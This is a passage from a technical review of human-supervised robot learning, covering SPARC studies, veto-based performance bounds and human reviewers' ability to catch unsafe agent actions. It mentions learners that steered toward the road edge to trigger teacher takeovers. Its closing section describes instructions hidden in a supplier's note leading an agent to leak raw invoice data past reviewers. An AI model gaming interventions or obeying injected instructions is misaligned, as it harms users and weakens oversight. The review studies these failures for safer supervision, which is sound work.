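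Thirty-eight of the 40 participants preferred SPARC. Half of the participants explained their preference with words such as "control", "command" or "what I want", although the question contained none of them. Ten people found Interactive Reinforcement Learning more natural, some because its robot seemed to think for itself or learn from its mistakes. Most participants in the kitchen task seem to have cared more about getting the cake baked than about the robot's independence. *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* recommends a compromise in which the robot can explore on its own but takes full advantage of a teacher when there is one.

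One of the researchers also taught the robot five times with each system, following the best possible strategy. The robot baked the cake in all ten tests. Teaching took an average of 0.60 minutes with SPARC and 4.5 minutes with Interactive Reinforcement Learning. There were no failures with SPARC and 3.2 per run with Interactive Reinforcement Learning, with which even an expert could not block every bad action.

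These expert runs show what SPARC can do at its best, but they give little evidence about supervision. A cake needs at least 28 actions, and 28 two-second review windows would take 56 seconds. The expert took only 36 seconds, and so must have commanded many of the actions without waiting for the window to close, which is closer to remote control than to watching and vetoing.

Senft and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm has advantages over replaying the teacher's commands, because the learned values remove loops from the demonstration and let the robot continue from any state along the route. The teacher can also stop giving commands once the robot's proposals are good. Many participants did so, and 37.5% of all participants let the robot bake a whole cake without any commands before sending it to the test.

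### Earlier feedback or more control?

The study doesn't establish that people teach better when they respond before an action than after it, because SPARC differed from its competitor in more than timing. The two most important differences are when the teacher responds and whether the teacher can name a better action. The table compares both systems on these two points, along with two methods from the previous section.

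| | Teacher scores the robot's action | Teacher supplies a better action |
|---|---|---|
| Before execution | Nexi, when it announces its next move | SPARC |
| After execution | Interactive Reinforcement Learning | CLIC |

The study compared systems in opposite corners of the table, so both factors changed at once. Interactive Reinforcement Learning doesn't fit its cell perfectly, since a click on an object guides the robot before it acts. The systems also handled rewards differently. SPARC rewarded every action the teacher commanded or allowed, while users of Interactive Reinforcement Learning had to reward good actions by hand.

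The paper's explanations mostly concern rewards and control. Senft and colleagues think Interactive Reinforcement Learning did badly largely because participants did not reward correct actions consistently, while the participants wrote about control. Having more control, or not having to reward correct actions, could help a teacher even if the robot had already acted. A robot that drops the spoon and is then told it should have mixed the batter has still received a specific correction.

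The reduction in failures depends more directly on timing, because a teacher cannot prevent an action that the robot has already completed. But the teacher also needs enough control to redirect the robot, and an ordinary remote control would provide both that control and the chance to intervene in time. The study therefore supports using early announcements, full control and automatic rewards together. It does not show how much of the improvement in learning came from the early announcements.

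To measure that, an experiment would have to give two groups of teachers the same commands, display and rewards, and let one group respond before each action and the other after it. In the second group, the robot would learn from the same kind of correction but would also have to deal with the consequences of its mistake. Neither the kitchen study nor the classroom study made this comparison.

Another problem is that the baseline, Interactive Reinforcement Learning, did much worse in the 2017 study than when Thomaz and Breazeal tested it. All but one of their 13 participants managed to teach the task, while only five of 40 (12.5%) succeeded in 2017. Differences in the participants' backgrounds may partly explain this. The original participants rated their knowledge of machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, near the middle of the scale, while the later group rated theirs at 1.8 out of 5, near the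 bottom.

The system also differed. Senft and colleagues had no access to the original code, so they rebuilt the kitchen and the learner from the published description. The original robot sometimes tried actions other than the one with the highest value, but the description lacked the settings needed to reproduce this, so theirs always took the highest-valued action. They expected this to help by keeping the robot on the path the teacher had shown it.

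Their update rule, which does not pass rewards back to earlier states, seems more likely to have hurt the baseline. When the robot finishes a cake, the reward for success reaches only the last of its 28 or more actions. This matters less with SPARC, where every action earns its own reward. In Interactive Reinforcement Learning, if a participant forgets to reward a good step, that step gets no credit from later rewards. The expert's five successes show that careful teaching could make up for this. Still, the median score of zero comes from beginners using this version of the method, so it doesn't establish a general result about feedback after execution.

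### A robot tutor in the classroom

In October 2019, Senft and colleagues published a classroom study in *Science Robotics* in which a teacher used SPARC to train Nao, a small humanoid robot, while it tutored children about food webs. Mistakes mattered more here than in the cake-baking task, where a failure wasted only a few minutes, because a lesson can't be reset after the robot confuses or upsets a child.

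The child and the robot sat on either side of a large touchscreen that showed ten animals. Each animal slowly lost energy, and the child kept it alive by moving it to something it could eat. A round ended when three animals ran out of energy. Every child played four rounds and took a test before the first round, after the second and after the last.

The 75 children, aged eight to ten, came from two primary schools in Plymouth. Senft and colleagues assigned 25 to each of three conditions. In the *passive* condition, the robot gave instructions but no help during the game. In the *supervised* condition, a teacher with a tablet trained the robot as it worked, and what it learned with one child carried over to the next. In the *autonomous* condition, the robot used what it had learned from all 25 supervised sessions. The program was unchanged except that software accepted every proposal after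 a short delay.

The teacher was a psychology PhD student who knew little about machine learning. She did not know the hypotheses or how the algorithm worked, though she later became an author of the paper. After she practised with two children, the researchers erased what the robot had learned and began the study.

The robot had 655 actions for moving an animal towards or away from another item, drawing attention to something on the screen, reminding the child of the rules, and congratulating or encouraging the child. It described each situation with 210 numbers between 0 and 1, such as the animals' energy, the distances between items, and the time since the child last touched something.

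With so many numbers, two situations rarely look alike, even when the same response suits both. The teacher therefore marked on the tablet which features had led her to each action. Suppose she congratulates a child one second after a correct feeding and marks only the time since that feeding. One second after the child later feeds another animal, the situation matches the earlier one exactly on the marked feature, even though all the animals have moved and their energy has changed.

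If the algorithm compared all 210 numbers, the match would barely affect the measured distance between the two situations. If the other 209 numbers were random and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the typical straight-line distance would be about 5.90, compared with 5.92 for two situations with nothing in common.

The learner stored each example as an action, the values of its relevant features and a reward. The reward was 1 if the teacher had selected or accepted the action and −1 if she had refused it. Twice a second, the learner searched its memory for the closest example of each action, comparing only that example's relevant features. It then estimated the reward for each action and decided whether to propose the best one. Unlike the kitchen version of SPARC, this version learned directly from refusals.

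The paper includes a log of one minute with the 23rd child. The teacher accepted two of the robot's eight proposals, responded to four by telling it to wait, and replaced the other two with different actions. She once stopped it from congratulating the child, then told it to do so a second and a half later, after the child had fed another animal. She also moved the mouse closer to some wheat. The child tried the butterfly first, then fed the wheat to the mouse a few seconds later.

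The autonomous robot learned much of this sense of timing. The researchers found no difference between the autonomous and supervised robots in how long after a feeding they used each of five types of action. The autonomous robot also used only types of action that the teacher had used. But it used four of the five types with a different frequency, so it had not fully copied her policy.

To measure what the children learned, the researchers asked them to connect animals to their food. Of the 120 possible connections, 25 were correct. A test score of 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect, so a child who drew five correct and three wrong connections scored 0.168. The learning gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the child covered between the first and last tests:

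g = (P_final − P_initial) / (1 − P_initial)

The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised robot and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The Bayes factor was 0.15, meaning the data were nearly seven times as likely if the robot's behaviour had no effect as if it had one. The children learned something from the game and the tests, but an active tutor did not measurably add to what they learned.

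There was strong evidence that the children discovered more correct feeding pairs with the supervised robot (Bayes factor 512) and the autonomous robot (246) than with the passive one. Rounds also lasted longer with the supervised robot. For the autonomous robot, the Bayes factor for longer rounds was 2.90, just below the usual threshold of 3, and an overall test of the three conditions was inconclusive. In the doctoral thesis *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, Senft (2018) reports an improvement of 10 to 30% in game measures.

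The comparison with a passive robot doesn't show how good the teaching was. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have done as well as the learned policy. A robot that encourages children at random moments may also keep them feeding animals. Because every supervised session used SPARC, the study also can't show whether the same teacher would have trained a better or worse robot by scoring its actions after it carried them out.

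### The teacher's workload

SPARC is supposed to take less work from the teacher as the robot's proposals improve. Senft and colleagues had reported such a decrease in 2015, when a second robot played the child. For each child in the classroom, they counted the proposals the teacher accepted, the proposals she refused and the actions she started herself. None of these counts showed a significant trend over the 25 children. The child's place in the sequence accounted for 2% of the variation in accepted proposals, 9% in refused proposals and 0.1% in actions the teacher started.

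The teacher nevertheless said the job got easier. Later in the study, she could type her observations on a laptop at the start of a session while keeping an eye on the tablet. Her diary suggests three rough phases. During the first three sessions, she concentrated on choosing good actions herself and paid little attention to the robot's proposals. In the third session, she wrote that she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". From about the fourth session, she considered more of the proposals, though she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth, she let it carry out many of its ideas, but she never fully trusted it. After many sessions, she reported that controlling the robot was really easy, "although I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions".

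Senft and colleagues think the robot made too many proposals, which sometimes left the teacher no time to judge them properly. In the logged minute with the 23rd child, the robot made a new proposal every seven or eight seconds on average. Counting button presses also doesn't fully measure the teacher's work. The count can stay the same while each decision gets easier, or fall while the teacher still has to watch every action the robot announces.

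Her habit of cancelling may also have slowed the learning. In session 13 she noted that the robot often suggested good things, but that she was "auto-skipping them". When a refusal stores a reward of −1, the robot learns that the good action was wrong. Passive approval causes the opposite error, because a bad action earns a reward when the teacher isn't looking. An overloaded teacher can make both errors, so neither the accepted nor the refused proposals reliably show what she thinks.

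In the autonomous condition, the software accepted every proposal, including any the teacher would have refused, and the children did about as well on every measure. Many of her refusals may therefore have reflected caution or personal preference. But her earlier vetoes had already shaped the learned policy, and the measures were too coarse to detect one badly timed remark, so the result doesn't show that she could have left the robot unsupervised from the beginning.

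The total teaching time was short. The 2019 paper gives a little over three hours, but the 2018 position paper by Senft and colleagues gives about an hour and a half for the same 25 children. According to the 2018 paper, the teacher reported making a few errors. A button on the tablet let her delete a mistaken example so that the robot would not learn from it. But the robot had no way to apologise to the child, because the designers had assumed that its supervised behaviour would always be correct.

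## When executed behaviour is at least as good as the teacher's

While a teacher with a veto is watching, a robot can behave well even if it has learned very little. Under three conditions one can prove how well. The executed policy, which mixes passed proposals with replacement actions, then earns on average at least as much as the teacher would earn alone, or falls short by no more than a known amount. The conditions are:

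- Every action the teacher lets pass is at most slightly worse than the teacher's usual behaviour in that state.
- When the teacher vetoes an action, the replacement comes from the teacher's usual policy.
- The teacher stays until the task is over.

The result does not guarantee anything about the learner's own policy. In two of the driving experiments below, learners that were not penalised for causing interventions learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, where the teacher would take over and drive well.

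### The executed policy as a formula

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, describe a method called HACO, in which a person supervises a learning driver. They write the executed policy π_E in terms of the learner's policy π_L and the teacher's policy π_T (the symbols are adapted here):

π_E(a | s) = π_L(a | s) (1 − I(s, a)) + π_T(a | s) G(s)

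I(s, a) is 1 if the teacher vetoes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. G(s) is the probability of a veto in state s, which is the total probability the learner gives to actions the teacher would veto. The first term covers proposed actions that the teacher allows, and the second covers the actions that replace vetoed ones.

If the learner tries to move out of the edge lane one time in twenty and the teacher always replaces "out" with "in", G(s) is 0.05. The executed policy then moves in with probability 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.

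The proof also needs a measure of how good a single action is. The advantage A_T(s, a) is the return to expect if the robot takes action a now and the teacher acts from then on, minus the return to expect if the teacher acts from the start. For the cup, with γ = 0.9, some advantages are:

| State | Action | Return if the teacher then takes over | Teacher's value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
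| Inner lane, 3 steps left | ahead | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Inner lane, 3 steps left | out | 6.56 | 8.1 | −1.54 |
| Edge lane, 2 steps left | in | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Edge lane, 2 steps left | ahead | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Edge lane, 2 steps left | out | −100 | 8.1 | −108.1 |

If the teacher doesn't always choose the same action in a given state, some choices may have a positive advantage and others a negative one. Averaged over the teacher's choices, the advantage is zero in every state, because the teacher's value is the average value of those choices.

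### The performance difference lemma

To get from single actions to whole returns, the proof uses a result that *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The performance difference lemma states that the gap between two policies' returns equals the sum of the discounted advantages that one policy collects, measured against the other:

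J(π_E) = J(π_T) + E[A_T(s₀, a₀) + γ A_T(s₁, a₁) + γ² A_T(s₂, a₂) + …]

J(π) is the expected return of policy π from the start of the task, and E is the average over runs of the executed policy. *RAPID* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots, uses the same idea to compare a student with its teacher. Each term in that comparison is the value lost when the student makes one decision and the teacher makes all the later ones.

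Suppose the cup starts in the inner lane with three steps left and makes two detours: out, in, ahead, out, in, ahead, ahead. It reaches the tray on the seventh move, so the return is 0.9⁶ × 10, or 5.31. The lemma gives the same number. The first "out" has an advantage of −1.54. The second, with two steps left, has an advantage of −1.71, which is discounted to −1.25 because it comes three moves later. The other moves have zero advantage, so the return is 8.1 − 1.54 − 1.25 = 5.31.

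The proof is short. An action's advantage is the average of

r + γ V_T(next state) − V_T(current state)

where r is the immediate reward and V_T is the teacher's value. When one adds up the discounted advantages along a run, the value of every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is the return of the run minus the teacher's value at the start.

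The advantages come from states that the executed policy visits. Covariate shift, which harms learning from recorded demonstrations, therefore doesn't weaken the result, provided the teacher also judges well in the unusual states the learner reaches.

### How far short the robot can fall

Let ε be the most that a passed action may lose, so that every passed action has an advantage of at least −ε. In state s, the average advantage of the executed action is

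Σ π_L(a | s) (1 − I(s, a)) A_T(s, a) + G(s) Σ π_T(a | s) A_T(s, a)

where both sums run over all actions. The second sum is zero, because the teacher's own choices have an average advantage of zero. The first contains only passed actions. Their probabilities add up to 1 − G(s), and none loses more than ε, so the whole expression is at least −(1 − G(s))ε. Adding this up over time with the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) gives

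J(π_E) ≥ J(π_T) − (1 − G) ε / (1 − γ)

where G is the average veto rate over the run, with early steps counting for more. If ε is zero, the executed behaviour is at least as good as the teacher's.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and G = 0.2, the gap is at most 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 4. Suppose the teacher earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100, while the learner's passed actions each earn 0.95 and have no other consequences. The robot then earns 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96 per step, for a return of 96. The gap here is exactly 4, so a tighter bound would require further assumptions.

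A higher veto rate tightens the worst-case bound, but it can also lower the return. This happens when the teacher replaces a proposal that was better than their own choice.

The formula for the executed policy assumes that a veto depends only on the state and the proposed action, whereas *Q-OIL* models people's interventions as also depending on the robot's progress over time. The bound still holds in that case as long as replacement actions follow the teacher's usual policy, because the proof depends only on how good each allowed action was, regardless of why the teacher allowed it.

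Measuring how much the vetoes helped requires comparing the supervised robot with the same learner acting alone, rather than with the teacher. *UOPD* (2026) makes this comparison for software agents that work through a task in several turns, applying the lemma with the student's values in place of the teacher's. Each intervention then contributes the difference in value between the teacher's action and the one the student proposed, assuming the student acts from then on. A good replacement therefore adds little if the student will undo it at the next step.

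### The price of a missed veto

So far the teacher has caught every action that loses more than ε. The following extension for missed vetoes is an original derivation from the lemma and not a published theorem. Let m be the average chance per step that such an action passes, and L the most that it can lose. The other passed actions still lose at most ε each, so the average loss per step is at most (1 − G)ε + mL, and

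J(π_E) ≥ J(π_T) − [(1 − G) ε + mL] / (1 − γ)

In the example with a reward of 1 per step, an action that ends the task for good loses 100. If the teacher lets through one such action in every thousand steps, the new term is 0.001 × 100 / 0.01 = 10, and the total gap grows from 4 to 14. The bound slightly overstates the loss here, because a robot that has broken down can't break down again. With no other losses, the exact return would be 90.9, while the bound gives 90.

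One serious miss in a thousand steps thus does more than twice as much harm as a small loss on four out of five steps. Like the reliability of silence, m depends on the learner's skill as well as the teacher's attention. If the learner makes half as many bad proposals, m falls by half.

### Vetoing whatever is worse

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, prove a similar bound for a method called TS2C, in which the teacher is also a program. The teacher takes over in a state if

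V_T(s) − Σ π_L(a | s) Q_T(s, a) > ε

Here Q_T(s, a) is the return to expect if the robot takes action a and the teacher acts from then on. The teacher therefore intervenes where the learner's average action would lose more than ε. Their Theorem 3.4 reads, in the same symbols,

J(π_E) ≥ J(π_T) − (1 − β) ε / (1 − γ)

This bound has the same form as the one above, with β in place of G, but the paper defines β as an intervention rate weighted by how much the teacher's and learner's policies disagree. The proof needs the unweighted rate, because it adds up a loss of at most ε for each step without an intervention, and the size of the disagreement does not enter that sum.

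The distinction between the plain and weighted intervention rates can matter. Suppose that a coin toss decides which of two kinds of state comes next, whatever the robot does. In one kind, the learner always picks a terrible action that the teacher would never pick, so the teacher takes over. In the other, the learner copies the teacher except for one time in a hundred, when it picks an action with a loss of 5. Its average loss there is 0.05, which a threshold of 0.05 just allows. With γ = 0.99, the executed policy falls 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 2.5 short of the teacher. The plain intervention rate, 0.5, gives exactly this gap, but the weighted rate, 0.99, would put it below 0.05.

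The slip barely affects the argument, because the appendix restates the theorem without the factor (1 − β), and that weaker version holds. But *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also uses the weighted rate, in a similar theorem about switching between a policy learned from a person and one that learns from rewards. That theorem replaces ε with a term that depends on how uncertain the value estimates are.

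TS2C also differs from a veto because it judges the learner's average action in a state, not the particular action about to happen. In the driving experiments, Xue and colleagues set ε to 1.2. With two steps left, a learner that moves out of the edge lane one time in a hundred has an average loss of 0.01 × 108.1, or about 1.08. This is below 1.2, so a teacher using that threshold would not intervene, and the cup would fall once in every hundred visits. A teacher who reviews each proposed action would stop every one of those moves.

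The theorem gives only a weak guarantee at these settings, so the case for TS2C rests mainly on its experiments. Xue and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and chose their thresholds to keep interventions below 5% of steps, so the bound on the shortfall from the teacher's return is at least 0.95 × 1.2 / 0.01 = 114. Expert drivers in similar tasks on the same simulator earned about 360 to 390 per drive, and discounting would lower those returns considerably.

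Two other driving papers state the result for ε = 0. *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (2024) claims that a mixed policy does at least as well as its teacher, and *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) claims the same for a mixture of a human-trained policy and a physics-based one. Both argue by induction on the length of the task, starting from a single step in which the switch picks the action with the higher immediate reward. For longer tasks, the switch has to compare long-run values.

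For example, one policy might move the cup straight ahead while the other moves it back and forth between the lanes three steps from the tray. No move there earns an immediate reward, so comparing immediate rewards always gives a tie. If ties go to the second policy, the cup never reaches the tray.

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* also states that the mixture's return equals the better of the two policies' returns. But switching well between the policies can earn a higher return than either alone, for instance if each is competent in a different half of the states.

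### Vetoing whatever is different

A teacher can also veto whatever they would not have done themselves. Xue and colleagues analyse a rule of this kind, in which the teacher takes over if the learner gives too little probability to the teacher's actions. The executed return then satisfies

|J(π_E) − J(π_T)| ≤ √2 (1 − β) R √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward per step, and H is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, which measures how varied the teacher's choices are. Here ε is a threshold on the logarithm of a probability, whereas earlier it was an amount of return. The printed theorem (equation 4) has the teacher's return in the middle of the inequality, where the executed policy's return belongs. This is apparently a misprint, since the proof in the appendix bounds the difference between the two returns.

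The square in the denominator can make the permitted gap very large. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, β = 0.2 and H − ε = 0.05, the permitted gap is about 2,530, although no policy can earn more than 100. At these settings, the theorem rules out no achievable return, either below or above the teacher's.

If the teacher allows only actions that resemble their own, the robot can't do anything better than the teacher would. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a learner stuck behind a slow car. The learner wants to overtake, but the cautious teacher prefers to follow. The teacher will block every attempt to overtake if they veto any action that differs from their own, but can let the learner pass if they veto only actions that are worse.

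By the lemma, a passed action with an advantage of 10, taken fifty steps into the drive, adds 0.99⁵⁰ × 10, or about 6, to the return. With ε = 0, every passed action adds zero or more, so the pair does at least as well as the teacher and may do better.

This gives the learner less freedom than it seems to, because the advantage assumes that the teacher drives from the next step on. If the cautious teacher took the wheel just after the car pulled out to overtake, they would probably drop back behind the slow car, and pulling out would have wasted a little time. Pulling out then has a slightly negative advantage, so a teacher with ε = 0 would have to veto it. A positive ε excuses small errors and also lets the learner begin manoeuvres that the teacher would not have finished.

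Xue and colleagues trained learners with strong, medium and weak teachers and tested the learners alone. TS2C learners did about equally well with all three, and outperformed the imperfect teachers. Learners under an action-based rule did much worse with the medium and weak teachers. In one recorded scene, the action-based teacher kept the car behind the vehicle in front, while TS2C let it overtake. The action-based rule did best on one task, a pendulum that the learner controls with a single number. Xue and colleagues suggest that the teacher's action is close to the best one on that task, so copying it does little harm.

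The value-based rule is harder to apply because it requires Q_T, which TS2C has to estimate from rewards using ten neural networks trained on 50,000 steps of the teacher's driving. The teacher also takes over when the networks disagree too much. A human teacher has no such estimates and must judge by watching whether an unfamiliar action is worse or just different.

A higher return is also not the same as fewer accidents. Xue and colleagues consider a combined reward that subtracts a penalty η for each unit of safety cost. The executed policy's expected safety cost is then at most

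C(π_T) + (1 − β) ε / (η (1 − γ)) + [J(π_E) − J(π_T)] / η

where C(π_T) is the teacher's own safety cost and J is the return without the penalty. If ε is zero and a crash costs 10, a robot that earns 20 more than its teacher may have up to two more crashes and still satisfy the bound. Anyone who wants the veto to prevent accidents has to set the penalty accordingly, or bound the accidents separately.

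### Bounds on accidents

Two driving methods take the second course and apply the lemma to a cost that is 1 whenever an action leads to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. V is then the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. Both papers call it a cumulative probability of failure, although it can exceed 1 if a run continues after a failure.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, use a trained program as the expert. Their method, EGPO, replaces a proposal if the expert itself would have been too unlikely to choose it. They prove that

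V ≤ ε / (1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ)]

with these quantities:

- ε is an upper limit on the expert's chance of taking an unsafe action in any state.
- η is the lowest probability density that the expert may give to an action that passes.
- K is the size of the largest set of actions that can pass in any one state. If an action consists of a steering angle and a pedal position, this size is an area.

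The 1 in the brackets accounts for the expert's own accidents. The next term covers unsafe proposals that pass. The expert gives each of these a density of at least η but gives all unsafe actions a total probability of at most ε, so the unsafe actions that pass cover an area of at most ε/η. The last term covers actions that are safe in themselves but lead to states where the expert may fail later.

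A stricter threshold shrinks the last two terms, but the bound is still much weaker than the limit for the expert driving alone. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bracketed terms add up to 120, so the supervised learner could have up to 120 times as many accidents as that limit.

In HACO a person decides when to intervene, and nobody can look up the probability that the person would have given to an action. Li, Peng and Zhou therefore introduce a separate error term κ for failures to intervene. As printed, their bound is

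V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

where ε and K have the same meaning as before, with the person in the expert's place. The square seems to be a mistake, because the preceding lines of the proof lead to ε. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* repeats the squared version. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001, κ = 0.001 and K = 1, the printed formula gives 0.11 and the corrected one 1.1. If a crash ends the drive, a limit of 1.1 crashes per drive is no limit at all.

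Li, Peng and Zhou describe κ as the probability that the person fails to intervene when the learner produces an unsafe action, but their formula measures the size of the set of unsafe actions that the person would let pass, regardless of how often the learner proposes them. A learner could therefore propose actions from one narrow, overlooked band at every step while κ stayed tiny. Both proofs exclude this case by assuming, in effect, that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1. That holds for the probabilities of separate actions such as "in" and "out", but a density over steering angles can be much higher. The miss rate m avoids the problem because it measures how often bad actions pass. Keeping the learner's probabilities in the calculation also replaces K with 1 − G, which can never exceed 1.

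The experiments give a better idea of the actual risk. During 30,000 steps of HACO training in a driving simulator, with a person in control for about 8,300 of them, the car had an average of 30 safety violations. The best trial-and-error method in the comparison had about 2,760, which Li, Peng and Zhou describe as a difference of two orders of magnitude, but it trained for a million steps. The rates per thousand steps were about 1.0 and 2.8, so most of the difference in the totals came from HACO's shorter training. Shorter training is still a benefit, because every step on the road carries risk.

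In HACO, the person also watched the moving car and took over with a paddle on the steering wheel, without seeing the proposed actions. This is a takeover in the terms used for SPARC, and the function I(s, a) in the formula is an idealised version of what the person did.

Peng and colleagues tested how far safety depends on the expert. They trained EGPO learners with their best expert, which completed 86% of its test drives, and with two earlier versions that completed 60% and 30%. Learners trained with worse experts had more accidents during training, as the bound would suggest. The guarantee on returns is limited in the same way, since a learner can do at least as well as a poor teacher and still do poorly.

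### When a fixed safe action replaces the teacher's choice

Engineers often give a supervised robot a standard response to a veto, such as stopping. This violates the condition on replacements. If the robot always takes action b after a veto, the zero in the proof becomes G(s) A_T(s, b), which can be well below zero.

Suppose the robot carrying the cup waits after every veto. The cup is in the edge lane with two steps left, and the learner proposes "out" at every step. Each wait has an advantage of −0.81, because it delays a return of 8.1 by one step. The cup stays safe but never reaches the tray, so the discounted losses add up to 8.1 and the final return is zero.

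One remedy is to copy the teacher's replacement actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a program that takes over vetoing from the human overseer also learns to imitate how the overseer replaced dangerous actions. The return then depends on how well the program imitates those replacements.

The other remedy is to settle for a weaker guarantee. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, replace dangerous proposals with the actions of a backup policy, and compare the robot's safety with that of the backup. The backup must be safe from the start of the task, but it need not earn much reward. If their system stops every proposal that is riskier than the backup's behaviour, the lemma shows that the guarded robot is at least as safe as the backup. The backup can be an external kill switch, in which case the robot is guaranteed to be at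 least as safe as one that has been switched off. That may be all that is needed, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish the job.

Their rule compares each proposed action's risk with the backup's instead of setting a fixed limit on danger. When the backup can't help, the rule stops intervening, whereas a fixed limit would keep blocking actions without making anything safer.

Wagener and colleagues also allow for errors in the risk estimates. If the estimates are off by up to δ, the allowed risk per step rises by (1 + γ)δ, and the bound on the discounted probability of failure over the whole run rises by (1 + γ)δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 raises that bound by about 0.2.

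### When nobody checks the passed actions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, study a teacher that reacts to danger after it has arisen. The teacher is a program trained in simpler traffic. It takes over when the previous step's safety cost, which measures how closely the car follows other vehicles, exceeds a threshold, and then drives until the episode ends. Nothing ensures that the learner's actions before the takeover were nearly as good as the teacher's, so the proof above doesn't apply.

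Huang and colleagues accordingly claim neither steady improvement nor formal satisfaction of their safety limits. They prove only that the executed return stays within a certain distance of the teacher's, above or below:

|J(π_E) − J(π_T)| ≤ √2 (1 − ω) R √(−log δ) / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the smallest probability the learner gives to any action in any state. The coefficient ω is the teacher's share of control, weighted by the disagreement between the policies, and R is again the largest reward per step. The bound accounts for how different the policies are, but not for which one is better.

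With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, ω must exceed about 99.7% for this bound to be tighter than the obvious one, that returns lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ). In the paper's highway simulations, the method reduced the crash ratio by 75% compared with a standard safe-learning algorithm, which may well be useful in practice but doesn't follow from the theorem.

### When the teacher leaves

The condition that the teacher stays is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the definition of the advantage. In the edge lane with two steps left, "in" and "ahead" both have an advantage of zero, so a teacher who will still be there at the next step can allow either action.

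Suppose the teacher leaves after this decision, and the learner still moves out of the edge lane one time in twenty. If the teacher let "in" pass, the cup is in the inner lane, where the learner behaves perfectly, and the expected return is still 8.1. If the teacher let "ahead" pass, the cup is in the edge lane with one step left, and the expected return drops to about 3.2. By the proof's standard, neither decision is a mistake.

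## Whether human teachers meet the conditions

A teacher meets the conditions of the proof by letting only nearly harmless actions pass and replacing the rest as they usually would. To do this, a person must understand each announced action, foresee where it leads, respond before the review window closes, stay attentive, and have a better action ready. Few researchers have measured these abilities in people who can stop a robot's action before it executes. Much of the recent evidence concerns software agents, which do computer tasks for a user and ask permission before steps such as deleting a file. These requests resemble SPARC's announcements, except that the agent usually waits for an explicit yes.

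### Understanding the announcement

Beginners in the kitchen study missed failures partly because they couldn't tell what the robot's gaze meant. Software agents announce their actions in words, which can be just as hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

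*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better announcement helps. Eighty volunteers, twenty for each of four displays, each judged twelve actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
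| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better displays more than halved the unsafe approvals, although the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. They had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers, since half the actions were violations. They also took far longer than SPARC's three-second countdown would have allowed.

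These figures may be too pessimistic for a robot with a few named moves, because "left" is easier to understand than a script. They may be too optimistic for an arm that moves continuously. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, consider it difficult and time-consuming for a robot to convey an action without taking it, and they designed their method for teachers who never see the next action. A name like "move out" also leaves out the speed and distance, which can matter.

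### Foreseeing the result

*Trial without Error*, in which people supervised programs learning to play Atari games, calls a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if changing course just beforehand can still prevent it. In Pong, a paddle about to enter a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen can still move up. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier and a last-moment move can't prevent the loss.

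Dropping the cup is locally avoidable, because the robot can still save it from the edge lane by moving "in". Suppose now that the edge lane is wet, and that any cup entering it slides off the table on the second move afterwards, whatever the robot does. The last chance to save the cup is then when the robot proposes "out" from the inner lane, which looks the same as it would on a dry table. With three steps left, the advantage of "out" falls from −1.54 to 0.81 × (−100) − 8.1, or −89.1. Because the advantage includes everything that follows, the proof requires a veto here, but only a teacher who knows about the water will give one.

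The experiments in *Trial without Error* included only locally avoidable catastrophes, so that the overseer needed no skill at the game. Their results therefore don't show how well people foresee harm many steps ahead.

Some harms can still be prevented at the last step but are hard to recognise there. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. Refusing would still prevent the harm, but the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Participants with the full log approved 29 of 80 such violations, compared with 10 of 40 that were evident from the request itself.

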